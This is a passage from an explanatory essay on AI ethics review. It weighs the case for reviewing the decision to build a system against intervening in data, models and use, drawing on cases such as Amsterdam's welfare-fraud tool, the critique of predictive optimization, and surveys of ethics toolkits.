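# Where AI harms originate and the case for intervening at the decision to build

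## The stages of an AI project and where ethical review usually happens

Ethical review of artificial intelligence (AI) means examining an AI system, or a plan for one, for the harm it could do to people. Companies, public bodies, universities and outside auditors carry it out, using methods from statistical tests to group discussions. Most of these methods start from a system that exists or soon will. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) note that research on responsible AI typically focuses on systems already in use and gives far less attention to the earlier decision to pursue a system.

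Some critics think this is backwards. They argue that many harms follow from the choice of a problem and the decision that AI should solve it, and that the important choice has already been made by the time anyone tests the model. Whether they are right depends partly on what people decide at each stage of a project, who those people are, and what it means to say that a harm began at one stage rather than another.

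### One project from start to finish

Organisations divide AI projects into stages in many ways. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a workbook for civil servants, lists twelve steps from planning the project to retiring the system, with the caveat that the steps overlap and repeat. This section uses eight broader stages to follow an invented project in which a city wants software to flag doubtful applications for welfare benefits so that investigators can check them.

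The project starts with *problem selection*, the choice of a real-world problem to work on before anyone defines a technical task. At the city's welfare office, some claims are false, payments arrive late, and many residents who qualify for help never apply. The elected official in charge of welfare and the head of the department choose to tackle false claims. The next stage is the *decision to build*, the explicit or implicit choice to address the problem with an AI system instead of another measure or none. The department could hire more caseworkers, shorten the form that applicants often fill in wrongly, or leave matters as they are. If it rejects a proposed system at this stage, Chappidi and Singh call the result *non-development*.

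Senior managers usually make the decision to build, but in local government this is often a decision to buy. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the seven could not develop their own AI. Such a city buys from a vendor that may already have made several of the later decisions. Cost thresholds in the purchasing rules also let employees acquire free or cheap tools without the usual checks on government purchases, so there may be no point at which anyone deliberates over whether to use them.

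*Problem formulation* turns the chosen goal into a technical task. The team has to decide what the software will predict, for which applicants, and from which facts about them. The quantity that a model learns to predict is its *target variable*. Dishonesty is the obvious candidate, but no database records it, so the team needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It chooses whether a past investigation led the office to reject, reduce or correct a claim. That proxy puts applicants who forged a payslip in the same class as applicants who misread a question. The choice of proxy can cause harm. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) cites a health care algorithm whose designers used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were, which added to racial disparities in who received extra help.

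Product managers and experts in the field are supposed to handle formulation, but in practice much of it can fall to programmers. In *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 practitioners about algorithms in the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. Developers played the largest part in most tasks and phases, and citizens were not involved in any. The developers sometimes chose which facts about a person should count as signs of fraud, without the guidance they needed from policy-makers and welfare experts.

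Developers also run the core technical stages of the project. At the *data* stage they assemble records of old cases and decide which years to include and how to handle missing entries. In *training* they choose a type of model and fit it to most of those records. In *evaluation* they test the model on records they held back, and decide which errors matter and how many they will accept. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the history of Smart Check, a real tool of this sort that Amsterdam built. The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics. Records like these cover only the people whom officials chose to investigate, so any bias in those choices passes into the model. The city tested for fairness by checking whether wrongful investigations fell equally on different groups.

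*Deployment* means putting the system to use on real people or tasks. Managers now decide how high a score triggers an investigation, whether a caseworker may overrule the score, and whether the applicant waits for money during the investigation. Elected representatives may hear of the project only at this point. Amsterdam's city council, for example, learned of Smart Check in the month its pilot began, after years of work. During *use*, caseworkers and investigators act on the scores, while managers watch the results and decide whether to carry on. *Abandonment* is a decision, at any stage, to stop building or using the system.

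This sequence suits a system with one job. The maker of a *general-purpose model* trains it without one intended use, so the project doesn't begin with a single problem. Others then adapt the model to many uses, and everyone who does so makes a new decision to build.

### Three meanings of "where a harm originates"

The stage where a harm "originates" can mean the stage where the harm occurs, the stage where someone made the choice that caused it, or the stage where someone could most easily have prevented it.

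Suppose a cleaner with three part-time jobs applies to the invented city for a top-up benefit. Her pay changes every week, and she enters one figure wrongly. The tool flags her, an investigation delays her first payment by six weeks, and she falls behind on her rent. The harm occurs in use, but its cause lies in problem formulation, because the target variable counted every corrected claim as a hit and people with irregular pay need more corrections. Yet the cheapest way to prevent the harm may be at deployment. Staff would have to reread thousands of old files to separate fraud from honest mistakes, whereas a rule that payments continue during an investigation would have spared her the arrears at little cost.

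A different harm falls on residents the tool never scores. Some who qualify for help decide not to apply because they hear that the city scores every applicant for suspicion. This is a *purpose harm*, meaning that it follows from what the system is for and would remain if the system were accurate and unbiased. It occurs once the tool is in use, but it is caused by the choice of false claims as the problem to solve. It was easiest to prevent at the decision to build, when the city could have dropped the idea in a meeting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, questioned this choice of problem when he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied.

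Sometimes a harm, its cause and the easiest way to prevent it all belong to the same stage. If an analyst copies applicants' bank statements to an unprotected drive and the statements leak, all three belong to the data stage, and a routine security check would have prevented the leak.

The three meanings call for different evidence. Incident records show where harms occur. Identifying a cause requires comparing the project with what would have happened under another choice. Finding the cheapest prevention also requires asking what people could have known at the time, and they know least early in a project, when stopping costs least. Amsterdam's pilot showed that its tool was biased and no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a check. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Nobody had those results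 at the outset, but an objection based on rights or proportionality does not need them. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022, two months before analysts ran the first model. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

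### What the usual instruments examine

Fairness tests, run mainly at evaluation, compare a trained model's errors across groups, for instance by checking whether the welfare tool wrongly flags migrants more often than other applicants. Black and colleagues point out that the usual testing software measures a disparity without locating the earlier choice that produced it. Teams often respond by adjusting the model or the data until the measured disparity shrinks. Tracing a disparity to its cause is hard even for people with training. In a class that one of these researchers taught, 37 students who had all taken a machine learning course heard a lecture on how choices at each stage lead to harm, then tried to explain a case themselves. Students who picked child welfare software blamed its harm to Black communities on the small number of racial categories in the data, which could not plausibly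 have caused it.

Documentation covers the data and the finished model. A datasheet records how a dataset was collected and what risks it carries, and a model card summarises a model's intended uses and limits. Checklists give a team questions to answer as it works, and may span several stages. Audits examine a system's behaviour more fully, often from outside and often once it is in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), for example, audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions. It also notes that few independent evaluations of deployed systems exist in employment and welfare, so review is patchy after deployment too.

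Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 responsible AI tools by the stages they address. They counted a tool as validated if its makers offered any evidence of a trial, even a hypothetical case study, and only 36.3% qualified. The validated tools covered the stages as follows, with many addressing more than one.

| Stage | Share of validated tools that address it |
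|---|---|
| Value proposition (whether an AI component would improve on the status quo) | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing | 47.6% |
| Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

Far more tools exist for the middle of a project than for its beginning or end. Only 18.3% of validated tools address organisational leaders, who have the most say over the decision to build, while 78.0% address developers. Only one tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, involves affected communities in deciding whether a system is worth having. These figures measure the supply of tools, not how often people use them or where harms arise, and a stage could have few tools simply because a decision about purpose is hard to capture in a form. Still, the research literature is similarly uneven.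 Black and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 papers on fairness, of which about 300 dealt with a particular stage, and found very little on whether to use machine learning at all.

Some guides do raise ethical questions at the start of a project. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) begin their six-stage guide, *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, with problem formulation. Their opening questions include whether the task needs AI and whether the model could hurt people even if it succeeds, but they leave the answers to the team. The Situate AI Guidebook gives public agencies questions to discuss before they commit to a tool. A question in a guide is still weaker than a *go/no-go review*, which takes place before work starts and can end in a decision not to proceed.

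Amsterdam made heavy use of the usual forms of ethical review on Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city audited the system extensively for bias, chose an explainable type of model over more opaque ones, brought in academics and consultants, and asked welfare recipients for their views. The recipients' committee opposed the project itself, but it could only advise, and the city went ahead.

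### What toolkits ask people to do

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined the work that AI ethics toolkits require. They used "toolkit" broadly, to include software, checklists, card decks and workshop exercises. In May and June 2021 they found 57 candidates by going through recent research papers and running Google searches that a practitioner might run. They left out 30, including classroom materials and toolkits that hardly anyone seemed to use, and chose the remaining 27 for variety. Technology companies helped produce 16 of these, and 11 included open-source code. The researchers then studied each toolkit's language about ethics, the people it mentioned, the work it involved and its treatment of the workplace.

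The study found that the 27 toolkits mostly set out technical work for individual practitioners, such as running statistical checks on a model, even where their documentation described fairness as both a social and a technical problem. Many advised teams to involve the people a system would affect, but offered little guidance on how to find or work with them, and usually treated them as sources of information with no power over the design. The toolkits also offered little help with power inside the organisation. A card deck from the design firm IDEO encourages any team member to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature does not feel human-centred, but this is of limited use to an employee whose manager wants to release the product. Only one toolkit contained resources for workplace organising.

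A data scientist who applied a typical toolkit to the welfare project would compare error rates and perhaps write a model card. She would find little to help her ask her superiors whether the city should be hunting for false claims at all. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark similarly found that public ethics statements direct scrutiny at design rather than at the decision to build. The evidence on toolkits is limited because Wong and colleagues read documents and did not watch people use them. Their sample was not meant to be representative, and it dates from 2021, before guides such as the playbook by Smith and colleagues.

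Critics of current practice want ethical review to take place when people decide whether to build a system, because no work on data or models can remove a harm that comes from the system's purpose. Defenders of current review methods prefer to intervene in data, models and use, where people can observe harms and measure whether a remedy works. Others object that developers cannot intervene in the decision to build, because executives, clients and public authorities make it.

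## The case for starting with the decision to build

Critics in several fields want ethical review to begin earlier, but none of them sets out the whole case in one place. This section assembles the argument from their main writings.

1. Some harms follow from what a system is for, or from using AI for the task at all, and no change to the data, the model or the rules of use removes them.
2. People settle whether those harms will occur when they choose a problem and decide to build.
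3. Reviewers who start from a proposed or finished system ask how to make it better and seldom ask whether it should exist.
4. A working system gathers users, budgets and defenders, so it becomes harder to withdraw with time.
5. Ethical review should therefore start at the decision to build, and "do not build" should be one of its possible answers.

The argument depends most on its first premise. If later work could remove every harm, an early review would only save money, and an organisation might sensibly wait until it had a model to test. One good example is enough to prove that later work cannot remove some harms. But how far review should change depends on how many real projects resemble that example, which is much harder to show. The argument also assumes that people can foresee enough of the harm when they decide whether to build, which defenders of later review dispute.

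### From interface design to machine learning

The idea began outside AI, in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Researchers in that field often end a study with suggestions for what to build. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) wanted the field to value a conclusion not to build just as highly, and proposed three questions for designers.

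One question is whether a low-tech approach, or no technology, would work equally well. Speakers on a conference panel suggested temperature sensors to help gardeners find the warm spots for tomatoes, but gardeners have done this without sensors for centuries and can ask their neighbours. Designers should also ask whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve. When researchers proposed a handheld device for taking notes in church, worshippers feared that it would disturb the stillness of the service. The remaining question is whether the technology replaces the actual problem with one that a computer can handle. A carbon calculator can compare the emissions of two cars, but it leaves out the disposal of a hybrid's battery and does not prompt anyone to consider a bicycle. The invented city in the previous section made a similar substitution when it used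 corrected claims as a proxy for fraud.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought the point to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which describes five traps for researchers who try to make models fair. In the "solutionism trap", researchers fail to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. They argue that this happens because researchers start with a model and add social context to it piece by piece, so they never reach a point where having no model is an option.

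Selbst and colleagues argue that adding more context will not help in two situations. In one, people still disagree about what fairness requires, and writing one definition into software fixes it in place while the political debate continues. In the other, the setting is too complex to model or depends on things nobody can measure. Their main example is pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Its designers would need to know how police, prosecutors and judges bias the records, and whether missing a hearing is mostly a sign of being poor. Where the stakes are high and the evidence is thin, they advise studying a tool's possible effects before introducing it. They reserve "heavy resistance" for systems that would need an impossible amount of information.

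Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that work on fairness can do damage even when it succeeds. They think the search for mathematical definitions of fairness treats a social problem as a computational one and has narrowed what ethicists, lawyers and journalists can imagine doing about AI. Their example is a facial recognition system that works poorly on women of colour because its training data contains too few of them. Adding more of their faces makes the system more accurate, but the designers who do so end up serving a project they might have opposed. The technologist Nabil Hassein made a related point in 2017, when he asked who would benefit if machines could reliably identify Black people.

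Powles and Nissenbaum would rather ask whether anyone should build these systems, and who decides. According to Capstan's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, they also call for accountability mechanisms outside companies and for the power to stop automated systems that do society too much harm. Their essay explains how attention to bias could distract from the question of a system's purpose, but it offers no evidence that the people now working on bias would otherwise have asked that question. An audit can also lead people to that question, as it did in Amsterdam, where the city dropped its welfare tool after seeing the results of a pilot.

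By 2020 the main academic conference on fairness in machine learning was discussing whether some systems should be built at all. *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2020) announced a 90-minute session there, prompted by calls for moratoria on facial recognition and by technology workers protesting under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt. The session gave equal time to when people should refuse to build and how they could refuse. Speakers included people from Facebook, OpenAI, Accenture and Google's Jigsaw unit. The organisers thought the question was common among critics with a background in the social study of technology but unfamiliar to many people trained in machine learning. They also conceded that an engineer who objects to a project usually has no say in whether it goes ahead.

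### What early ethics statements left out

If reviewers seldom ask whether a system should exist, the omission ought to show in the documents that tell them what to ask. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, looked for it in seven prominent public statements about ethical AI, published between December 2015 and May 2018. The statements came from:

- the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies
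- OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company
- the Center for Humane Technology, founded by former technology workers
- the research community Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning
- Axon, which makes police equipment and had just announced an ethics board
- the academics and practitioners behind the Montreal Declaration
- the human rights groups behind the Toronto Declaration.

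They used *frame analysis*, a method for examining how a text makes one view of an issue look like common sense through what it stresses and omits. Greene labelled passages by theme and refined the labels as he went. For example, he labelled a passage that stressed academic credentials "expertise", and later divided that label into technical, legal and other kinds. Hoffmann and Stark then reviewed the themes and noted where statements diverged, and the team labelled passages again in response to some of these divergences.

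Greene and colleagues found that the ethics statements they reviewed treated AI as an inevitable force that experts could only steer. None of the statements scrutinized the ethics of business decisions as much as the ethics of design decisions. The Montreal Declaration asked whether an autonomous machine should be able to run an abattoir, but its principles were about designing AI to serve good ends. Greene and colleagues call this theme "better building" and report that no statement offered "not building" as an alternative.

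They call the Toronto Declaration a partial exception. It says companies "should consider not deploying" a machine learning application where the risk of discrimination or other rights violations is too high or impossible to reduce. This applies after a company has built the system, and only asks the company to consider holding it back. The Partnership on AI could also count as an exception, because it promised to oppose the development and use of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions, and development includes building.

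The study supports the third premise only for early public statements. It covers seven, a small sample chosen for their prominence and closed before Google published its AI principles. Public statements also reveal little about what happens inside an organisation, which may turn down projects without announcing it. Still, an employee who opposed a project could have found almost nothing to quote in these early statements.

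### Three routes from the decision to the harm

A decision to build can cause harm because the purpose is bad, the task cannot be done, or the system becomes too entrenched to remove.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), the best-known illustration of a bad purpose, is a satirical report on a company that turns elderly people into food. The company's software finds people with few social connections, picks out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The paper then applies the standard principles of fairness, accountability and transparency. An audit shows that the software selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but a far smaller share of most other groups, down to 0.7% in one. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the rates now run from 41.2% to 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men has not changed, so the company has made the system fairer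 by killing more people in the other groups. For accountability, each victim gets ten seconds to object and may speak to a human operator. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, and a website lets the public try the model.

In the discussion, Keyes and colleagues drop the satire and say that such an approach ignores whether killing the elderly is wrong in principle. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) applies the same satire to language models. Its fictional product can adapt to many groups' values about whom to mulch, so the target is "alignment" with human preferences instead of fairness.

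The satire proves the weak form of the first premise, because a system can pass every test and still be monstrous. It is less useful for judging purposes on which decent people disagree. Nobody needs a review to reject mulching, but Amsterdam's officials and its Participation Council disagreed in good faith about scoring welfare applicants.

A less shocking example comes from medicine, where a tool can have a good purpose and work well but still cause harm. De Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, considers a tool that accurately predicts disease. A person who feels healthy and may never fall ill becomes a "patient-in-waiting", with more tests and appointments. Once the risk is known, the patient may feel irresponsible for declining monitoring, and the doctor may feel negligent for not offering it. A doctor who rejects the tool's advice may have to justify the choice, while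 one who follows it can share the blame if things go wrong. Accuracy does not remove these burdens, and may increase them by making a prediction harder to ignore. De Melo-Martín does not conclude that hospitals should do without such tools, and says that early prediction could often save lives. A purpose harm should therefore be weighed against the benefit, and is only sometimes enough to decide whether to build the tool.

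Other projects fail because nobody could do what the system is supposed to do. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticize critics and policy-makers for tending to debate whether AI products are ethical while assuming that they work. They argue that weighing a product's harms against its benefits makes sense only if the product works. They sorted 283 technology failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause, drawing the cases from a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies.

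The causes fall into four groups, of which only "impossible tasks" is plainly a reason not to build. Some tasks are impossible in concept. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would detect criminality from a person's face, but faces have no plausible connection to criminality beyond the prejudice in who gets labelled a criminal. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the necessary data does not exist. Police who want to predict crime would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, but their records reflect where they patrolled and which victims came forward. A more capable model does not help, because it still has no accurate records to learn from.

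The remaining groups cover engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Many of these failures could have been avoided without abandoning the project. When Idaho built a formula to set support limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, its developers had to throw out two-thirds of the historical records because of errors. Raji and colleagues class this as poor implementation, since better data might have produced a usable formula. They illustrate each group with selected cases and do not estimate how common each group is, so the 283 failures cannot all count as evidence for stopping projects at the start. Even whether a task is practically impossible can depend on the developer, because one organisation may hold data that another lacks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI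 (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced the taxonomy for general-purpose AI, but treated it mainly as an issue of product safety and of users misunderstanding what a product can do.

The third route is entrenchment. Raji and colleagues cite a welfare automation scheme in Indiana, where denials of applications rose by 54%. The governor kept the scheme, having committed the state to a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies. New York's transport authority continued with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. A whole class of systems can also become entrenched. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that software for predicting people's futures spread so fast that challenging it now seems almost unthinkable.

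Their own examples also show organisations withdrawing tools. In 2017 the health technology company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Outside researchers measured 0.63 in 2021, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after critics attacked a similar one in Pennsylvania. These cases suggest that entrenchment delays withdrawal more often than it prevents it, though a delay of several years across hundreds of hospitals is itself a serious harm.

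### Predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues offer the most detailed attempt to show that there should be a presumption against building a whole class of systems. The class, which they call *predictive optimization*, covers systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and serve as the basis for a decision about that individual. A college that uses such a system to admit applicants by their predicted first-year grades is one example, but a college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers falls outside the class because the model copies past judgments and doesn't predict a future event. A tool that flags doubtful welfare claims is a borderline case because it looks for errors that are already in the claim form.

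Officials normally decide such cases by fixed rules, which are crude, or by human judgment, which is inconsistent and often biased. Predictive models are attractive because they are supposed to be accurate, fair and less expensive, and they seem to let officials avoid an argument about values. To test these claims, Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so families move house to improve their children's scores. Because accidents are rare, the developers trained the model on speeding violations, and it works less well than promised. Teenagers who pass think they are safe and drive less carefully. Wang and colleagues contend that most real applications are no better, and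 that people have just got used to them.

To find real applications, they searched 387 news reports, papers, web pages and modelling contests. They found 47 possible examples and chose eight that were consequential, widespread, still in use and well enough documented to study.

| System | What the developers want to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
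| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm |
| EAB Navigate | Risk of dropping out | Continued enrolment or graduation, depending on the college |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as at high risk |
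| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Health care costs |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy |

Against these systems they set seven shortcomings, each of which they trace to a step that every such project has to take.

- **Intervention versus prediction.** An accurate prediction does not tell anyone which action will help. A student may be likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, and tutoring will not keep her.
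- **Mismatch between target and goal.** The model predicts a proxy. Arrests stand for crime, for example, and police arrest some groups more readily than others.
- **Distribution shift.** The people in the training data differ from those the system will score. One pretrial tool used data from 300 US jurisdictions, yet in some places that adopted it the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the data, so courts detained too many people.
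- **Limits to prediction.** Much of what happens to people depends on chance or on facts that nobody records.
- **Disparate performance.** Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm does not change the conditions behind the disparity.
- **Lack of contestability.** People need explanations and appeals, which cost time and money and so eat into the promised savings.
- **Strategic behaviour.** People change what they do to improve their scores, and those who understand the system gain most.

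Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every shortcoming in every system, and conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". They don't rely on a full theory of legitimacy, only on the minimum condition that a system meets the goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency by which its makers justify it. They want developers and the officials who use their products to show that a system does no harm, by answering 27 questions before deployment. Until now, campaigners have had to prove that each new system does harm. Under the proposal, developers without satisfactory answers would not be allowed to proceed. The abstract of the version published in 2024 says instead that these shortcomings cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

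The evidence is uneven. Of the 56 combinations of eight systems and seven shortcomings, Wang and colleagues mark 22 as having concrete evidence and 34 as having partial or circumstantial evidence. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied heavily, account for 12 of the 22. All seven entries for the insurance system Velogica are partial. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible, but gaps in the evidence cannot confirm the pattern. They also did not choose the eight systems at random. Their claim about other systems depends on the argument that every such project takes the same steps and meets the same obstacles.

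The presumption also varies with the stakes. Wang and colleagues raise little objection to a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and advertises to them. They demand more of a public body than of a private firm, and more when the people affected cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, or when the system imposes burdens such as detention rather than offering opportunities. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, shares its flaws or causes other serious harms.

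### Reasons not to build and reasons to build better

A shortcoming counts against building only if a competent team could not remove it and still have a system worth running. Most of the seven may or may not meet that condition, depending on the project.

| Shortcoming | Build better if | Do not build if |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention versus prediction | A trial finds an action that helps the people the model selects | A measure that needs no prediction would do as much good |
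| Mismatch between target and goal | A closer measure exists | Nobody records the outcome that matters, or anything close to it |
| Distribution shift | Local data and regular checks close the gap | The missing outcomes are impossible to collect |
| Limits to prediction | A modest model still improves on current practice | No model improves on current practice enough to justify its cost |
| Disparate performance | Better data reduces the errors that hurt people most | The remaining errors would deepen an injustice that another measure could ease |
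| Lack of contestability | The organisation can pay for real explanations and appeals | That cost cancels the savings that justified the system |
| Strategic behaviour | The model can use facts that people cannot easily fake | The score rewards harmful behaviour |

The best general reason not to build a predictive system is that prediction has limits, which better engineering may not overcome. COMPAS uses up to 137 facts about a defendant. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and a simple formula using two facts came close. A court that learns this has no reason to buy the complex product. It might still use the simple formula if judges do worse on their own, because low accuracy counts against a system only in comparison with the alternative.

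A mismatch between what a system predicts and what it should predict is less often a decisive reason not to build, because developers can sometimes change the target, as they could with the health care system that predicted costs instead of need. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat mismatch as a problem of validity, which in social science means whether a measure captures what it is meant to. They turn it into questions that an organisation can discuss when it decides "whether and how to build". If nobody can name a defensible target at that stage, the project fails before the organisation has spent much on it.

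Disparate performance is a weaker reason than it looks. Wang and colleagues rely on a mathematical result about groups in which an outcome occurs at different rates. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants in group A would miss court, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A tool flags half of those who would miss court in each group, and two-thirds of its flags are correct in each group. It then flags 300 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, and 150 in group B, 50 of them wrongly. Among defendants who would turn up, it wrongly flags 100 of 600 in group A (16.7%) but only 50 of 800 in group B (6.3%). No adjustment can equalise these two percentages while keeping the share of missed appearances flagged and the share of correct flags equal across the groups, unless the tool flags nobody wrongly. This means that nobody can promise a tool that is fair in every sense at once. But a judge with the same accuracy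 would produce the same disparity, so the result doesn't show that the tool is worse than the judge.

Whether people can contest a score, and whether they change their behaviour to get a better one, depends on the cost and on the particular score. One scheme for allocating donated kidneys was rejected at the proposal stage, before any patient received a score, partly because of the incentives it would create. It would have favoured the patients whom a model expected to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

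In reply to this sorting, Wang and colleagues accept that developers can address individual shortcomings by running trials, using simpler models or adding human oversight. But they point out that each repair moves the system away from predictive optimization and from what made it attractive. A product that needs local data, a trial lasting years and a staffed appeals office is no longer quick, cheap or easy to transfer between places. This is a persuasive argument against the product as vendors usually sell it, but it does not show that an organisation willing to pay for the repairs should build nothing. Where an organisation should build nothing, Wang and colleagues suggest returning to fixed rules, making the resource less scarce, or drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

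### Prediction and intervention

The gap between predicting an outcome and improving it has since become a research subject of its own. Some economists think the gap often does not matter. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella does not affect the rain, so a person needs only a good forecast, and they argue that many policy problems are similar. Wang and colleagues reply that they have never come across a real policy problem in which officials could choose the best action without studying cause and effect.

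Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) take up the dispute in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper that grew out of a workshop in Canada. Its many contributors include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. The paper argues that introducing a predictive model changes a policy. Evaluators should therefore judge it as they would any other policy, by whether people's lives improve, which accuracy on old data cannot show.

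The results are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising scheme guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. In an older trial, researchers gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the best programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

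Sepsis warning tools are especially useful to compare because different products were built for the same task. In an outside test, Epic's tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Other warning systems led doctors to treat more patients, and deaths fell after one hospital system introduced such a tool, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Wang and colleagues used Epic's tool to illustrate the limits to prediction, but the other results suggest that much of the problem was that product and how hospitals used it. That is a reason to build better tools.

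Liu and colleagues nonetheless give the decision to build a firmer basis than a general suspicion of technology. They ask an organisation to compare a model with what it would do without one, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang. For housing vouchers, the alternative might be a list of priority categories that mixes medical need with local ties and old ideas about who deserves help. The organisation should also count the full cost of developing or buying the model and running it, because the same money could pay for other changes. Allocating scarce places more precisely may achieve less than creating more places. In the invented city, managers would have to compare the fraud tool with hiring more caseworkers and shortening the form. They can make a rough comparison before anyone writes code, but the mixed results suggest that they will often need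 a trial to learn whether a promising system works.

### Conditional doubt and outright refusal

These arguments are not a general case against AI. Baumer and Silberman title one of their closing recommendations "Don't Stop Building" and say that they have built systems themselves. Wang and colleagues let a developer overcome the presumption with good answers. On this view, a review at the decision to build examines one project and can end in approval.

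In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) defend outright refusal of chatbots and other products that companies sell as AI. They call it untenable to admit the harms of these products while making room for responsible use, and they report hearing the same arguments from people who try. Some point to users with real unmet needs, and Bender and Muldowney answer that a real need does not make the product a good way to meet it. Others say that they personally know how to use the tools safely. Bender and Muldowney ask how such users could know that, and add that promoting one's own careful use sets a risky example.

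Their refusal has limits too. They reject "AI" as a category because it lumps together technologies with little in common, and they are happy for journalists and researchers to use optical character recognition, which turns images of text into searchable text. They also ask what need a tool would serve and how else someone might meet it, much as Baumer and Silberman did in 2011.

The two positions differ on what could justify a system. For Wang and colleagues, a developer could do much to justify one by showing that it was accurate, fair and open to challenge. Bender and Muldowney also ask for evidence that tools work as advertised, but much of their objection is to the companies that make the tools and those companies' growing power over governments. A successful trial at one welfare office would not answer that objection, because the office would still be supporting companies they regard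 as bad actors.

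## The case for acting on data, models and use instead

An organisation can see what goes wrong and test whether a remedy works once it has data, a model and some users. If it refuses the project at the start, it can do neither, and it gives up whatever good the system would have done. Many known harms also come from choices in the middle of a project, which a team can change without dropping the system.

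### Seven sources of harm

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) divides the causes of harm by where they enter the life cycle of a machine learning system. It begins with two imaginary projects. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague's model rates women as poor candidates for laboratory jobs, so he adds more women to his data too, but nothing changes. His model learned from scores that people had given to candidates, and the added scores carry the same prejudice.

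Each of the seven sources has a name ending in "bias".

| Source | Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Data | The data is accurate, but the world it records leads to a harmful model | Software that learns word meanings from news articles links "nurse" and "engineer" to gender |
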